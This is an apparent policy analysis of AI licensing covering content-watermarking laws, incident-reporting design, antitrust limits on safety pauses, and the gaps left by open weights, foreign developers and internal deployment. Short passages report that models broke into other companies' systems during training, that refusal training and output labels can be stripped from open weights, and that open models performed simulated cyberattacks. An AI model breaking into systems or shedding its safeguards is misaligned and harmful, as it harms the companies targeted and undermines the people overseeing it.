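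Each developer must provide a free tool that checks whether its system made a file, or direct users to another company's tool that does. The developer can't store personal information found in the files people check, except what the law strictly requires. The tool can't show personal information from a file unless the person it concerns has agreed, after being warned that it can't be retracted from copies already in circulation. This protects people such as photographers in dangerous places, who may want to prove that a picture is genuine without revealing who took it.

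From 1 January 2027, *AB 2713* (CalMatters, 2026) requires social networks, file-sharing sites, mass-messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users to look for provenance data and show users what it indicates about the content's origin. These platforms may not knowingly delete the data, but they don't have to act on marks that don't work with a widely adopted standard. A platform could therefore display C2PA metadata and ignore a developer's private watermark, although the watermark is more likely to survive. This exemption is reasonable because a platform can't read a secret pattern without the developer's help, but it means the most durable marks are the least certain to be read.

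Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) adds that, from the same date, sites that host AI systems for download may not knowingly offer systems that lack the hidden disclosure. This is the closest California comes to a market-access condition, since a developer that doesn't comply could lose the sites that distribute its model. From 2028, makers of cameras and recorders must let users include provenance data in the content they capture.

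The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. One continuing violation would cost about $1.8 million a year, which could close a small company but would barely affect a large one. Officials do not check generators before they launch.

| | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must mark | Services that generate content | Providers of generative AI systems | Providers of image, video and audio generators |
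| Does it cover text? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who must read the mark | Platforms | Nobody in general | Large platforms, from January 2027 |
| Check before launch | Yes, through filing and app stores | No | No |
| Sanction | Measures under other laws | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | $5,000 per violation per day |
| Position in December 2026 | In force since September 2025, with repeated campaigns | In force for new and older systems | In force for developers only |

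The European and Californian rules are similar enough for one set of marks to satisfy much of both. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes the chairs of the European working group on marking, who described the two sets of rules as aligned.

### Compelled speech

In the United States, a company can argue that a compulsory label forces it to speak and so violates the First Amendment. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests a court might apply. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. The intermediate test, from the *Central Hudson* case, applies to commercial speech and requires that a law directly serve a substantial interest without going further than necessary. The most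 lenient test, from *Zauderer*, allows the government to require purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures that aren't unduly burdensome.

A current case may show which test courts will choose for AI. Elon Musk's xAI is challenging AB 2013, a different California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal applied the intermediate test and refused to suspend the law, but cautioned that xAI might still win. Popular AI reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) that the federal appeals court heard arguments on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that if the court applied strict scrutiny and ruled broadly for xAI, few disclosure laws of any kind would be safe.

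A hidden provenance mark is easier to defend than most disclosures. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts about a product and avoid judgments on disputed subjects. A mark that gives a system's name, its version and the date follows that advice, and it doesn't suggest that the image is harmful or misleading. California also weakened one possible objection when it dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label, because an invisible mark doesn't interfere with what an artist wants to show. AI Law Wiki's *California AI Transparency Act* had identified no major constitutional challenge to the law by May 2026, but developers' duties hadn't yet started.

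The duties on platforms are more open to legal challenge, because a platform has to show users a message it may not want to show, beside content that somebody else made. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down another California law, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election deepfakes, because it conflicted with the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for their users' posts. AB 2713 should be easier to defend, since it only requires platforms to pass on information already in the file, while the deepfake law made them judge whether a video was deceptive. If a court struck down the platform duties anyway, California would keep its marks but lose most of their readers, which would make the marks less useful.

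### What to make a condition

A licence could require image, video and audio generators to attach C2PA metadata and a durable watermark to their output. It should also require developers to make their watermarks readable through one common service. With separate detectors, a newspaper might have to send an unpublished photo to 20 companies to check it. If each detector wrongly flagged one genuine photo in 1,000, about 2 percent of genuine photos would be flagged at least once. A common service could set a stricter overall error rate and delete each photo after checking it.

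Before launch, the regulator could test how well the marks survive by compressing, cropping and screenshotting 1,000 outputs, reposting them on the main platforms, and counting the marks that the common service still detects. With that sample, a measured survival rate of 90 percent would be accurate to within about two percentage points. To be reasonably sure that the service wrongly flags fewer than one in a million genuine images, the regulator would need to run about three million of them through it without an error. It should repeat both tests when developers change their watermarks, and publish the survival rate for each platform.

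Text watermarks aren't ready to be a licence condition. Paraphrasing can remove them, and a teacher or employer who trusted a detector too much could accuse an honest writer. Developers can keep using them under the European code while researchers measure how long they last in ordinary use. A licence also shouldn't require developers to store everything their models write, because this would certainly cause a large loss of privacy for a doubtful benefit.

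Refusing a whole model because its image marks failed a test would be excessive, since watermarks don't prevent cyberattacks or the design of biological weapons, the main risks that lead governments to consider licensing frontier models. The regulator could hold back only the feature that generates images or voices until its marks pass, and let the developer release the rest. A separate law would have to cover platforms, because they don't need an AI licence to display images. That law should take effect no later than the licence condition, because until platforms read the marks, developers would be adding labels that few people see.

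## Who would write, run and pay for the shared system?

A shared incident-reporting office or watermark detector needs a technical standard, an operator and a budget. These can come from different organisations, as they do in US caller ID authentication, and an AI regulator could divide the work similarly. But with so few frontier developers, each would have a lot of influence over the organisations doing the work.

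### Who writes the standard

A government agency can make a standard binding and must usually let the public comment on it first, but the process can take years. In 2022 Congress told the US cybersecurity agency to define which cyberattacks on critical infrastructure a company must report. Four years later the definition was still unsettled, Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of a federal framework OpenAI proposed in June. OpenAI's framework relies on the equally unsettled term "critical safety incident". Khan also warns that an agency that keeps revising its own rules is open to influence from the most technically capable company. Public comment protects against this, but it slows every revision.

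An industry forum can work faster because its members know how their systems fail. But these companies would also have to file the reports, so they benefit from a narrow definition of an incident.

Standards bodies usually have more varied members, though companies can still manipulate them. In 1980 the US National Fire Protection Association was about to vote on whether to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its model code, which many states and cities adopted as law. Steel pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by four votes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law applied to this conduct, even though governments later adopted the code.

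A fourth option is a market of licensed private assessors. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this model, praises the FRONTIER Act for letting assessors compete and improve their methods instead of writing one testing method into law. Competition makes sense for judging whether a developer's safeguards work, because nobody yet knows the best way to do it, but less sense for a shared protocol. If five assessors each designed their own incident form, the reports would be hard to combine.

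For incident reporting, the regulator should decide what counts as an incident, who must report it and how soon, because these are legal duties. A standards body can write the data format. Developers should take part in both, but they shouldn't have a majority of the votes.

### How a private document becomes law

An agency can adopt a private standard through incorporation by reference, which means naming the document, its edition and its date in a regulation. The document then binds companies as if its full text were printed there. This saves the agency years of drafting, and companies may already use the standard.

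Many standards bodies pay for their work by selling copies, so when a law incorporates a standard, people may have to buy it to read the rules they must obey. US agencies must make sure that the documents they incorporate are "reasonably available", which doesn't always mean free. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. let a nonprofit post such standards online without the publishers' permission. In 2024 the European Union's highest court ruled that the Commission couldn't withhold toy-safety standards that formed part of EU law. An AI regulator could avoid the problem by choosing a body that publishes its standards free, as the internet engineers behind caller ID authentication do.

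Patents can make a compulsory standard expensive, because companies can't switch to something else and the owner of a patent on part of it can demand high royalties. In the early 1990s Dell told a standards body that it had no patents on a new connection for computer graphics. After manufacturers had adopted the standard, Dell claimed that they were infringing one of its patents. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US antitrust law, made Dell give up the claim in 1996. Standards bodies now commonly ask members to disclose relevant patents and license them on reasonable terms. Before adopting an AI standard, the regulator should get royalty-free licences in writing, especially for watermarking, where developers have created their own methods.

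A standard incorporated into regulation is also difficult to update. US federal rules let a regulation incorporate only a particular edition of a standard, so a newer edition has no legal force until the agency amends the regulation. This prevents a private committee from changing the law without public comment. An AI standard could become outdated within a year, so the regulation should contain only the parts that are likely to last, such as deadlines and the basic contents of a report. The regulator could consider new editions on a fixed date each year and accept the old one for a while, as the FAA did for ADS-B, an aircraft tracking system.

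### One operator or several

The choice between public and private operators is also open. Khan argues that with roughly five frontier labs to assess, a government-run service could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would accept tests by a government agency or by private bodies that the government authorises and inspects.

A private monopoly can work if the regulator can replace it. When Americans change phone companies and keep their numbers, a single contractor updates the national database. By 2015 the industry was paying the contractor, Neustar, close to $500 million a year. A rival won the next contract by bidding less than $1 billion for seven years, but the handover took until 2018.

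| Operator | Earlier example | Cost | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One public body | Robocall Mitigation Database | No profit margin, but needs a steady budget | Independent of developers, but exposed to political pressure |
| One private contractor | US phone number database | Can rise sharply without a competing bid | Depends on who awards and renews the contract |
| Several certified operators | CBRS databases | Each operator builds its own system | Operators may compete by being lenient |

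Having several operators makes a system more reliable but can also make its records easier to steal. Suppose each operator is out of service 1 percent of the time and has a 5 percent chance of a serious break-in each year. If their failures were unrelated, adding a second operator with a full copy of the records would cut the time with no service from about 88 hours a year to less than one. But the yearly chance of at least one break-in would rise to almost 10 percent, and a break-in at either operator would expose every developer's records.

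If two operators each held half the developers' reports and no copies of the rest, a break-in at one would expose only half the reports, but an outage at one would still stop half the developers from reporting. Two operators that used the same software could also fail together. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in many organisations at once.

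For incident reports, secrecy matters more than constant service. A developer can phone the regulator during an outage, but nobody can recall a stolen report that explains how to bypass a model's safeguards. One operator with a simple backup channel is therefore probably better than several operators that each hold a full copy of the reports. The database should hold short summaries, while developers keep the technical details until they have fixed the flaw. Salt Typhoon's break-in to US phone networks is a strong reason for a regulator not to collect secrets it doesn't need.

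The priorities are different for a common watermark detector, which can delete each image after checking it and so has less to steal. Newspapers would want quick answers from it during an election. Several operators could run it, as long as they protected the watermark keys well.

### Who pays

Suppose the shared system costs $20 million a year and has ten members, three with revenue of $40 billion each and seven with revenue of $100 million each.

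| How the regulator sets fees | Fee for a large developer | Fee for a small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $2 million (0.005% of revenue) | $2 million (2% of revenue) |
| In proportion to revenue | About $6.6 million (0.017%) | About $17,000 (0.017%) |
| Proportional, with small developers exempt | About $6.7 million (0.017%) | Nothing |

Exempting small developers from the fee would cost large ones little, because the small ones pay less than 1 percent of the total. But three companies would then pay for the whole system. Their payments should be compulsory and go through the regulator, so that the companies can't threaten to withhold money from an operator that criticises them.

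Public funding makes sense because most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to the public. But legislators may create duties without funding them. The broader Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for its AI office from 2027 to 2029. The FRONTIER Act authorises no such funding and gives the new office only limited power to charge fees. It would be safer to build the system with public money and run it on fees. The operator should also keep a reserve so that it can still receive reports during a government shutdown.

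### Would a licence entrench the largest developers?

Trump's adviser David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. They do, but an industry can thrive even when newcomers struggle to enter it. Large firms can even profit from costly rules if those rules hurt their rivals more.

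Some evidence from privacy law suggests that a new rule can favour large firms without doing so permanently. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. In the first week, websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones such as Google, so concentration in the supplier market rose by 17 percent. Both effects had faded by the end of the year.

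Thresholds can protect small AI developers from most of the cost. Suppose a round-the-clock reporting team costs $1.5 million a year. That is 1.5 percent of revenue for a developer with $100 million in sales, and setting fees in proportion to revenue doesn't reduce it. But under the FRONTIER Act, a developer counts as large only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, or about $333 million a year. The same team would add less than half a percent to that spending. Incident reporting alone is therefore unlikely to keep out a company that can afford to compete at that level.

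Audits and tests before release could cost much more, especially if they delay a startup's only product. Khan calls them a "tollbooth" for startups entering the frontier tier, and argues that their effect depends on where the threshold is and who pays. A regulator could subsidise a newly covered developer's first assessment and give the developer a year to build its reporting team. The regulator should also publish how long applicants of different sizes wait for a decision, since long waits can hurt small companies more than fees do.

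### When competitors may cooperate

US antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or restricting output, as illegal "per se", without considering their benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A company that breaks the law may have to pay private plaintiffs three times their losses.

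Exchanging safety information is probably lawful. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) writes that sharing incident reports and testing one another's models are unlikely to raise serious legal concerns. Sharing planned prices or release dates is riskier, because it could help competitors coordinate. Developers still hesitate to share information. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect rivals copying their models' outputs. The companies remained uncertain how much they could lawfully share.

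Agreements to hold back a model are much riskier. Felstead applies antitrust law to a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers would pause work after a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities.

| Type of pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause together | Considerable, because a court may treat it as a per se illegal limit on output |
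| Each developer promises a common auditor that it will pause if any developer's model fails | Still significant, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the defence |
| A law or regulation requires the pause | None for complying with the requirement |

These risks became a public dispute in September 2026. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI responded favourably the same day, though OpenAI's Sam Altman said companies needn't wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. Six days later, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated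 antitrust laws*, 2026). The plaintiffs don't object to each company slowing down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

The subscribers will have to prove there was an agreement. Executives who publicly support the same idea haven't necessarily promised each other anything, and courts have refused to infer a conspiracy from similar behaviour alone. But if the companies did make a firm agreement to slow down, their concern about safety might not be a legal defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

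The Trump administration has shown little sympathy for an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a similar response to the companies' request for protection if they coordinate a slowdown.

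There is still little official guidance on collaboration between competitors. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 guidelines in December 2024, and in February 2026 they asked the public what new guidance should cover. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, urged them to create safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The Mercatus Center asked for clearer guidance on shared standards and safety testing.

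Companies can also ask the Justice Department how it may respond to a specific plan. The department resumed answering these requests in July through its business review letters, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice* (2026). A favourable letter would reassure developers, but it wouldn't stop customers from suing.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance or review letters instead. One warned that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law allows more joint safety work than one would think from the argument over a waiver.

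Felstead would go further. He favours an exemption for exchanging information about frontier risks, modelled on one Congress created for cyber threats in 2015. He also suggests amending the law on joint research to cover temporary safety pauses that have a transparent process and outside review. The exemption for information seems worthwhile because it would permit useful warnings without letting companies agree on prices or output. An exemption for pauses is harder to justify because a joint slowdown could save each developer billions of dollars in computing costs, and a regulator couldn't easily tell whether they had agreed to it for safety or for profit.

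A legal mandate would solve much of the antitrust problem, because developers that comply with it aren't conspiring. But it would protect only the conduct it requires. If a licence obliged developers to report incidents to a common office, they still couldn't use the office's meetings to agree on launch dates. Any developer operating in Europe would also have to follow EU competition law.

The regulator, not the members, should decide whom to exclude. In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange made its members cut their direct telephone lines to firms owned by a Texas broker, Harold Silver, without explaining why. The Supreme Court ruled in 1963 that the exchange had violated antitrust law, because it had acted without giving Silver notice or a hearing. Competitors that disconnected an AI developer from a shared system on their own initiative would risk a similar ruling.

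### A worked licence condition for incident reporting

Suppose Congress created an AI licence on 1 March 2027 that required each large developer to connect to an incident-reporting system. A government office would run the system, and members would fund it in proportion to their revenue. The table shows one possible design.

| Element | Rule | Earlier case that suggests it |
|---|---|---|
| Tested specification | By 1 June 2027, two separately written programs must exchange 50 invented reports without losing any information | V2V, which failed partly because its two radios couldn't communicate |
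| Pilot | From June to August, four developers report invented incidents and real near misses | The early ADS-B programme in Alaska |
| Dated deadline | The office publishes the final rule on 1 September, and developers must connect by 1 January 2028 | ADS-B's fixed date of 1 January 2020 |
| Grace period | Until 31 March, developers with technical problems may file by secure web form without penalty | The FAA's temporary relief for operators with older GPS receivers |
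| Sanctions before refusal | The office gives 14 days' notice, then imposes daily fines for up to 30 days, then bars new launches | Notices before removal from the Robocall Mitigation Database; limits on new customers for internet phone companies without proper 911 service |
| Appeal | An official outside the office decides within 10 working days, and the developer can then go to court | The export controls on Anthropic, which came without a clear route of appeal |
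| Outage rule | Developers report by telephone and file in full within 24 hours after service returns | CBRS sensor failures during storms |
| Review date | Independent reviewers report by 1 January 2030, and the condition expires a year later unless the regulator renews it | The GSM reservation, which lasted 22 years |

This timetable allows ten months from the law to the deadline. The FRONTIER Act would give its new Under Secretary only 180 days to set up confidential reporting, which leaves little time for a trial. AI developers need new software and procedures rather than new equipment in thousands of aircraft, so the ten years allowed for ADS-B would be far too long. But many aircraft owners waited until the last few weeks to comply, so the office should make each developer pass a connection test by 1 November. It would then have two months to help those that failed.

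The daily fine could be 0.01 percent of annual revenue. A developer with revenue of $100 million would pay $10,000 a day, and one with $40 billion would pay $4 million. Thirty days of fines would cost either company 0.3 percent of its annual revenue.

If a developer still hadn't connected after 30 days, it couldn't launch a new frontier model. Its existing models could keep running, so customers wouldn't suddenly lose a service because of a reporting failure. If the developer appealed, the ban on launches wouldn't take effect until the appeal was decided, unless the developer was hiding an incident that was still causing harm. As in aviation, the office should not punish a developer merely for reporting an incident.

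An outage at the reporting office shouldn't delay a launch either. The CBRS rule for sensor failures would be too strict here, because a report made by telephone creates no danger comparable to interference with naval radar.

The reviewers should count how many incidents developers reported, how quickly warnings reached other companies, and how many safeguards those companies changed as a result. They should compare the reports with incidents that became public in other ways, to estimate how many the system missed. If developers have filed hundreds of reports and nobody has changed a safeguard because of them, the regulator should redesign the system or let the condition expire.

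## Which models and developers would a licence not reach?

A licence only affects companies that need something from the government that issues it. It may not affect people who run published weights on their own machines, developers in other countries, or companies that keep their best models for their own staff.

How much those absences matter depends on what the shared system is for. In the earlier incident-reporting example, sharing among five developers gave each a 41 percent chance of learning about a particular flaw in a given year. If one developer leaves, the other four still have a 34 percent chance. A scheme meant to keep a dangerous ability away from everyone is much more fragile, because an attacker needs only one model outside it.

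### Published weights

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor all use, ban users or withdraw the model. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, remains in the weights, but people can often reverse it. They can also delete the software that labels the model's output.

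The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared each open model with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score. On 3 December, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

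Other measures give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI found in May that open models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a longer lag for cyberattack skills. AISI's July estimate was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in the spring. Public tests may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions.

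A model that trails the most capable ones can still do harm. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that an earlier Moonshot model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't prevent it from attacking. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies to small, poorly protected organisations.

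A licence based on computing power could miss such models even if their developers were American. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a little over half the European Union's threshold and about a seventeenth of the threshold in the American bills. Newer open models may have used more.

### Before release, at the host, or not at all

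A regulator has the most control before the developer publishes the weights. It could remove the model's refusal training and test what an attacker could then do. Kimi K3 suggests that there can be time for this. Moonshot launched a hosted version on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes released their results on 23 July, but had no power to delay the release of the weights.

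The White House's voluntary testing framework doesn't cover American open-weight models for now. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in August that officials might add them if the models became much more capable.

Another option is to regulate the companies that host open models. The largest models don't fit on ordinary computers. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, and even at one byte each they would fill the memory of more than 30 high-end consumer graphics cards. Many customers therefore rent access from a hosting company, which could screen requests, report incidents and join an exchange of misuse signals, as the developer of a closed model would.

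A criminal group could still rent bare servers and run the model itself. Smaller models also catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models that can run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. If large open models take three months to reach a given ability and models that run on home computers take twelve, duties on hosts would help for about nine months.

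Governments could also choose to exempt open models. AISI notes that open models let organisations keep their data private and adapt a model without depending on its developer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. But a frontier licence wouldn't cover a small speech model, so this example supports a high threshold for licensing more than an exemption for every open model.

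Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a site that distributes open models, used one to defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

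Licensing only closed models would still give defenders some time. If open models are four to seven months behind on cyberattacks, software companies could use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses first, but they would have to deliver the fixes quickly. In an October experiment by Epoch AI, the Chinese open model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but hadn't yet sent them to users.

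A slow licensing process would waste this advantage. With Raschka's gap of 93 days, a closed model held for a three-month review would come out at about the time an open one matched it. Regulators should therefore keep reviews short or give trusted defenders access during them.

### Developers in other countries

A government can restrict a foreign developer's access to customers or to computing power, but each method leaves something out.

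| Control | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Local sales | Subscriptions and business contracts | Free downloads |
| App stores | New installations of a phone app | Websites and published weights |
| Cloud services | Hosting of a named model in the country | Private servers and foreign clouds |
| Chips | Training of future models, and service to large numbers of users | Existing models, smuggled chips and chips from other suppliers |

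Italy's action against DeepSeek shows the limits of controlling an app. In January 2025 DeepSeek's chatbot disappeared from Italian app stores, and the data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, but anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights.

The Trump administration considered stronger measures in 2026 but held back. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that a government panel had approved adding the companies to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. The administration delayed the listing to avoid friction with Beijing. Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, reported that the administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models in August, and that Nvidia and other technology companies opposed it. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning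 Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found in October that Washington was relying on procurement bans, technical defences and support for American open models instead.

The Entity List would be a weak way to stop Americans from using Chinese models. It mainly controls what Americans send to a listed company, so it might not prevent them from downloading weights the company gives away.

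*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that officials discussed a milder idea in November. American companies that use Chinese models would have to say so on their websites. These include Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. The plan might embarrass some companies into switching, but it wouldn't bring Alibaba into a shared safety system.

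### Chips as a condition

Chips give governments more influence over foreign developers, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes letting a developer accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if it follows domestic safety rules. A country could import them only if a new international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Inspectors would begin with a register of chips and random audits, and later use security features built into the hardware.

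Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less attractive if developers found ways to train powerful models with less computing power. Kimi K2.5 is some evidence that they already have, at least for models somewhat behind the frontier. But a developer also needs chips to serve millions of customers, so chip controls could limit how widely a hosted model is used even if they came too late to prevent its training.

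Congress is considering a narrower condition in the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have some way of verifying that nobody has diverted them to a prohibited country. The government could choose inspections, statements from companies or location signals. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. A signal in a fibre-optic cable covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because the network may be busy.

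The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking would work. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who sponsors the bill, said Nvidia staff told him they could do it. Nvidia did not put this in writing.

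*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises a version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version allows "periodic" audits, which a smuggler could prepare for, and gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection about audits is sound, since surprise inspections are much harder to evade.

The bill is one of three on chip security that senators may add to the annual defence bill. The full House and a Senate committee had passed their versions of the defence bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for a group of chip restrictions (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Location checks were therefore still a proposal in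 early December.

Even if the bill passes, it will restrict chips by location without requiring their users to join a safety system. A developer in an approved country could use properly located chips to train a model without reporting any incidents. Requiring membership would take a further rule, which would have to cover rented computing as well as chip sales, since a developer can use chips in another country without owning them.

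### Will other countries follow a large market?

Companies sometimes adopt one market's rules everywhere because separate versions cost more. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect, and argues that it depends partly on whether a company can easily divide its product by market. Anthropic's decision to apply its European content marks worldwide fits the theory. But Porsche withdrew the petrol Macan from the EU rather than update it, and in 2024 Meta didn't license the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 models to companies based there.

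AI developers can vary some parts of their business by country more easily than others. They train a large model once for the whole world, so one country's rules on how they train and protect it may benefit everyone. They can send the same incident report to several governments with little extra work. But they can easily launch in one country before another, so a licence that causes long delays gives them a reason to launch elsewhere first. A reporting duty is therefore more likely to spread abroad than a slow approval process.

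The market is split between the United States and China. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, and Chinese regulators run their own filing system. If each country had a group of five developers sharing incident reports, as in the earlier example, combining the two groups would raise each developer's chance of learning about a flaw from 41 to 65 percent. The two governments could exchange anonymous lessons without opening their markets, although each would worry about revealing weaknesses to a rival.

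### Models that never leave the company

A rule that applies only from public release does not cover the period when a developer uses a model only for its own work. Kwon and Casper explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that such models often have fewer safeguards and more access than public ones. Employees may use a version that complies with every request. The model may be able to change the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems.

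Models can also harm outsiders before launch. Xinhua reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged that their models broke into other companies' systems during training. A licence that applied only at launch would not have covered those break-ins.

Kwon and Casper compared four laws and bills as they stood in January 2026.

| Law or bill | How it treats internal use | Main weakness |
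|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably covers a model once the company puts it to work for itself | Requires the detailed model report only when the model goes on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Requires large developers to assess internal risks and send the state confidential summaries every quarter | Doesn't define "extensive" internal use or require developers to register |
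| New York's RAISE Act | Has similar duties, and requires large developers to register every two years | Registers developers but not their internal models |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Requires developers to hand over code, data and weights on request | Bans deployment only outside the developer's custody |

The FRONTIER Act would also require quarterly summaries. These are better than nothing, but a regulator that doesn't see the underlying test results has to trust the company's description of them.

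A regulator can't ask for a model's records unless it knows the model exists. Users, journalists and competitors examine a public model, but often only employees know about an internal one, so legal protection for whistleblowers is especially important. California protects some employees who report AI risks, but Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law.

A licence might also fail to cover capabilities that a model gains gradually after it is assessed. A company might assess a model in January, then train it on new data every day in February and connect it to more tools. By March the model could be much more capable, although no single change seemed large enough to report. California, New York and the EU all leave much of the judgement about which changes are large enough to the developer.

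A licence could instead apply when employees begin to rely on a model for important work or give it access to sensitive systems. Kwon and Casper consider this well targeted but hard to verify. They also discuss a limit on the total computing power a company uses to run the model. Regulators could check that more easily, though it might cover a harmless model that does a lot of routine work and miss a dangerous one that does little.

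The simplest design would require a developer to join the incident-reporting system before it begins training a frontier model, and to report incidents from then on. If it failed to do so, the regulator could refuse to let it launch its next product. Most leading developers sell access to their models, so this threat would give them a reason to report incidents from their internal work as well. It wouldn't affect a company that used its model only to trade shares or design its own products. To find such a company, a regulator would need a tip from an employee or records from the data centre that supplies its computing power.
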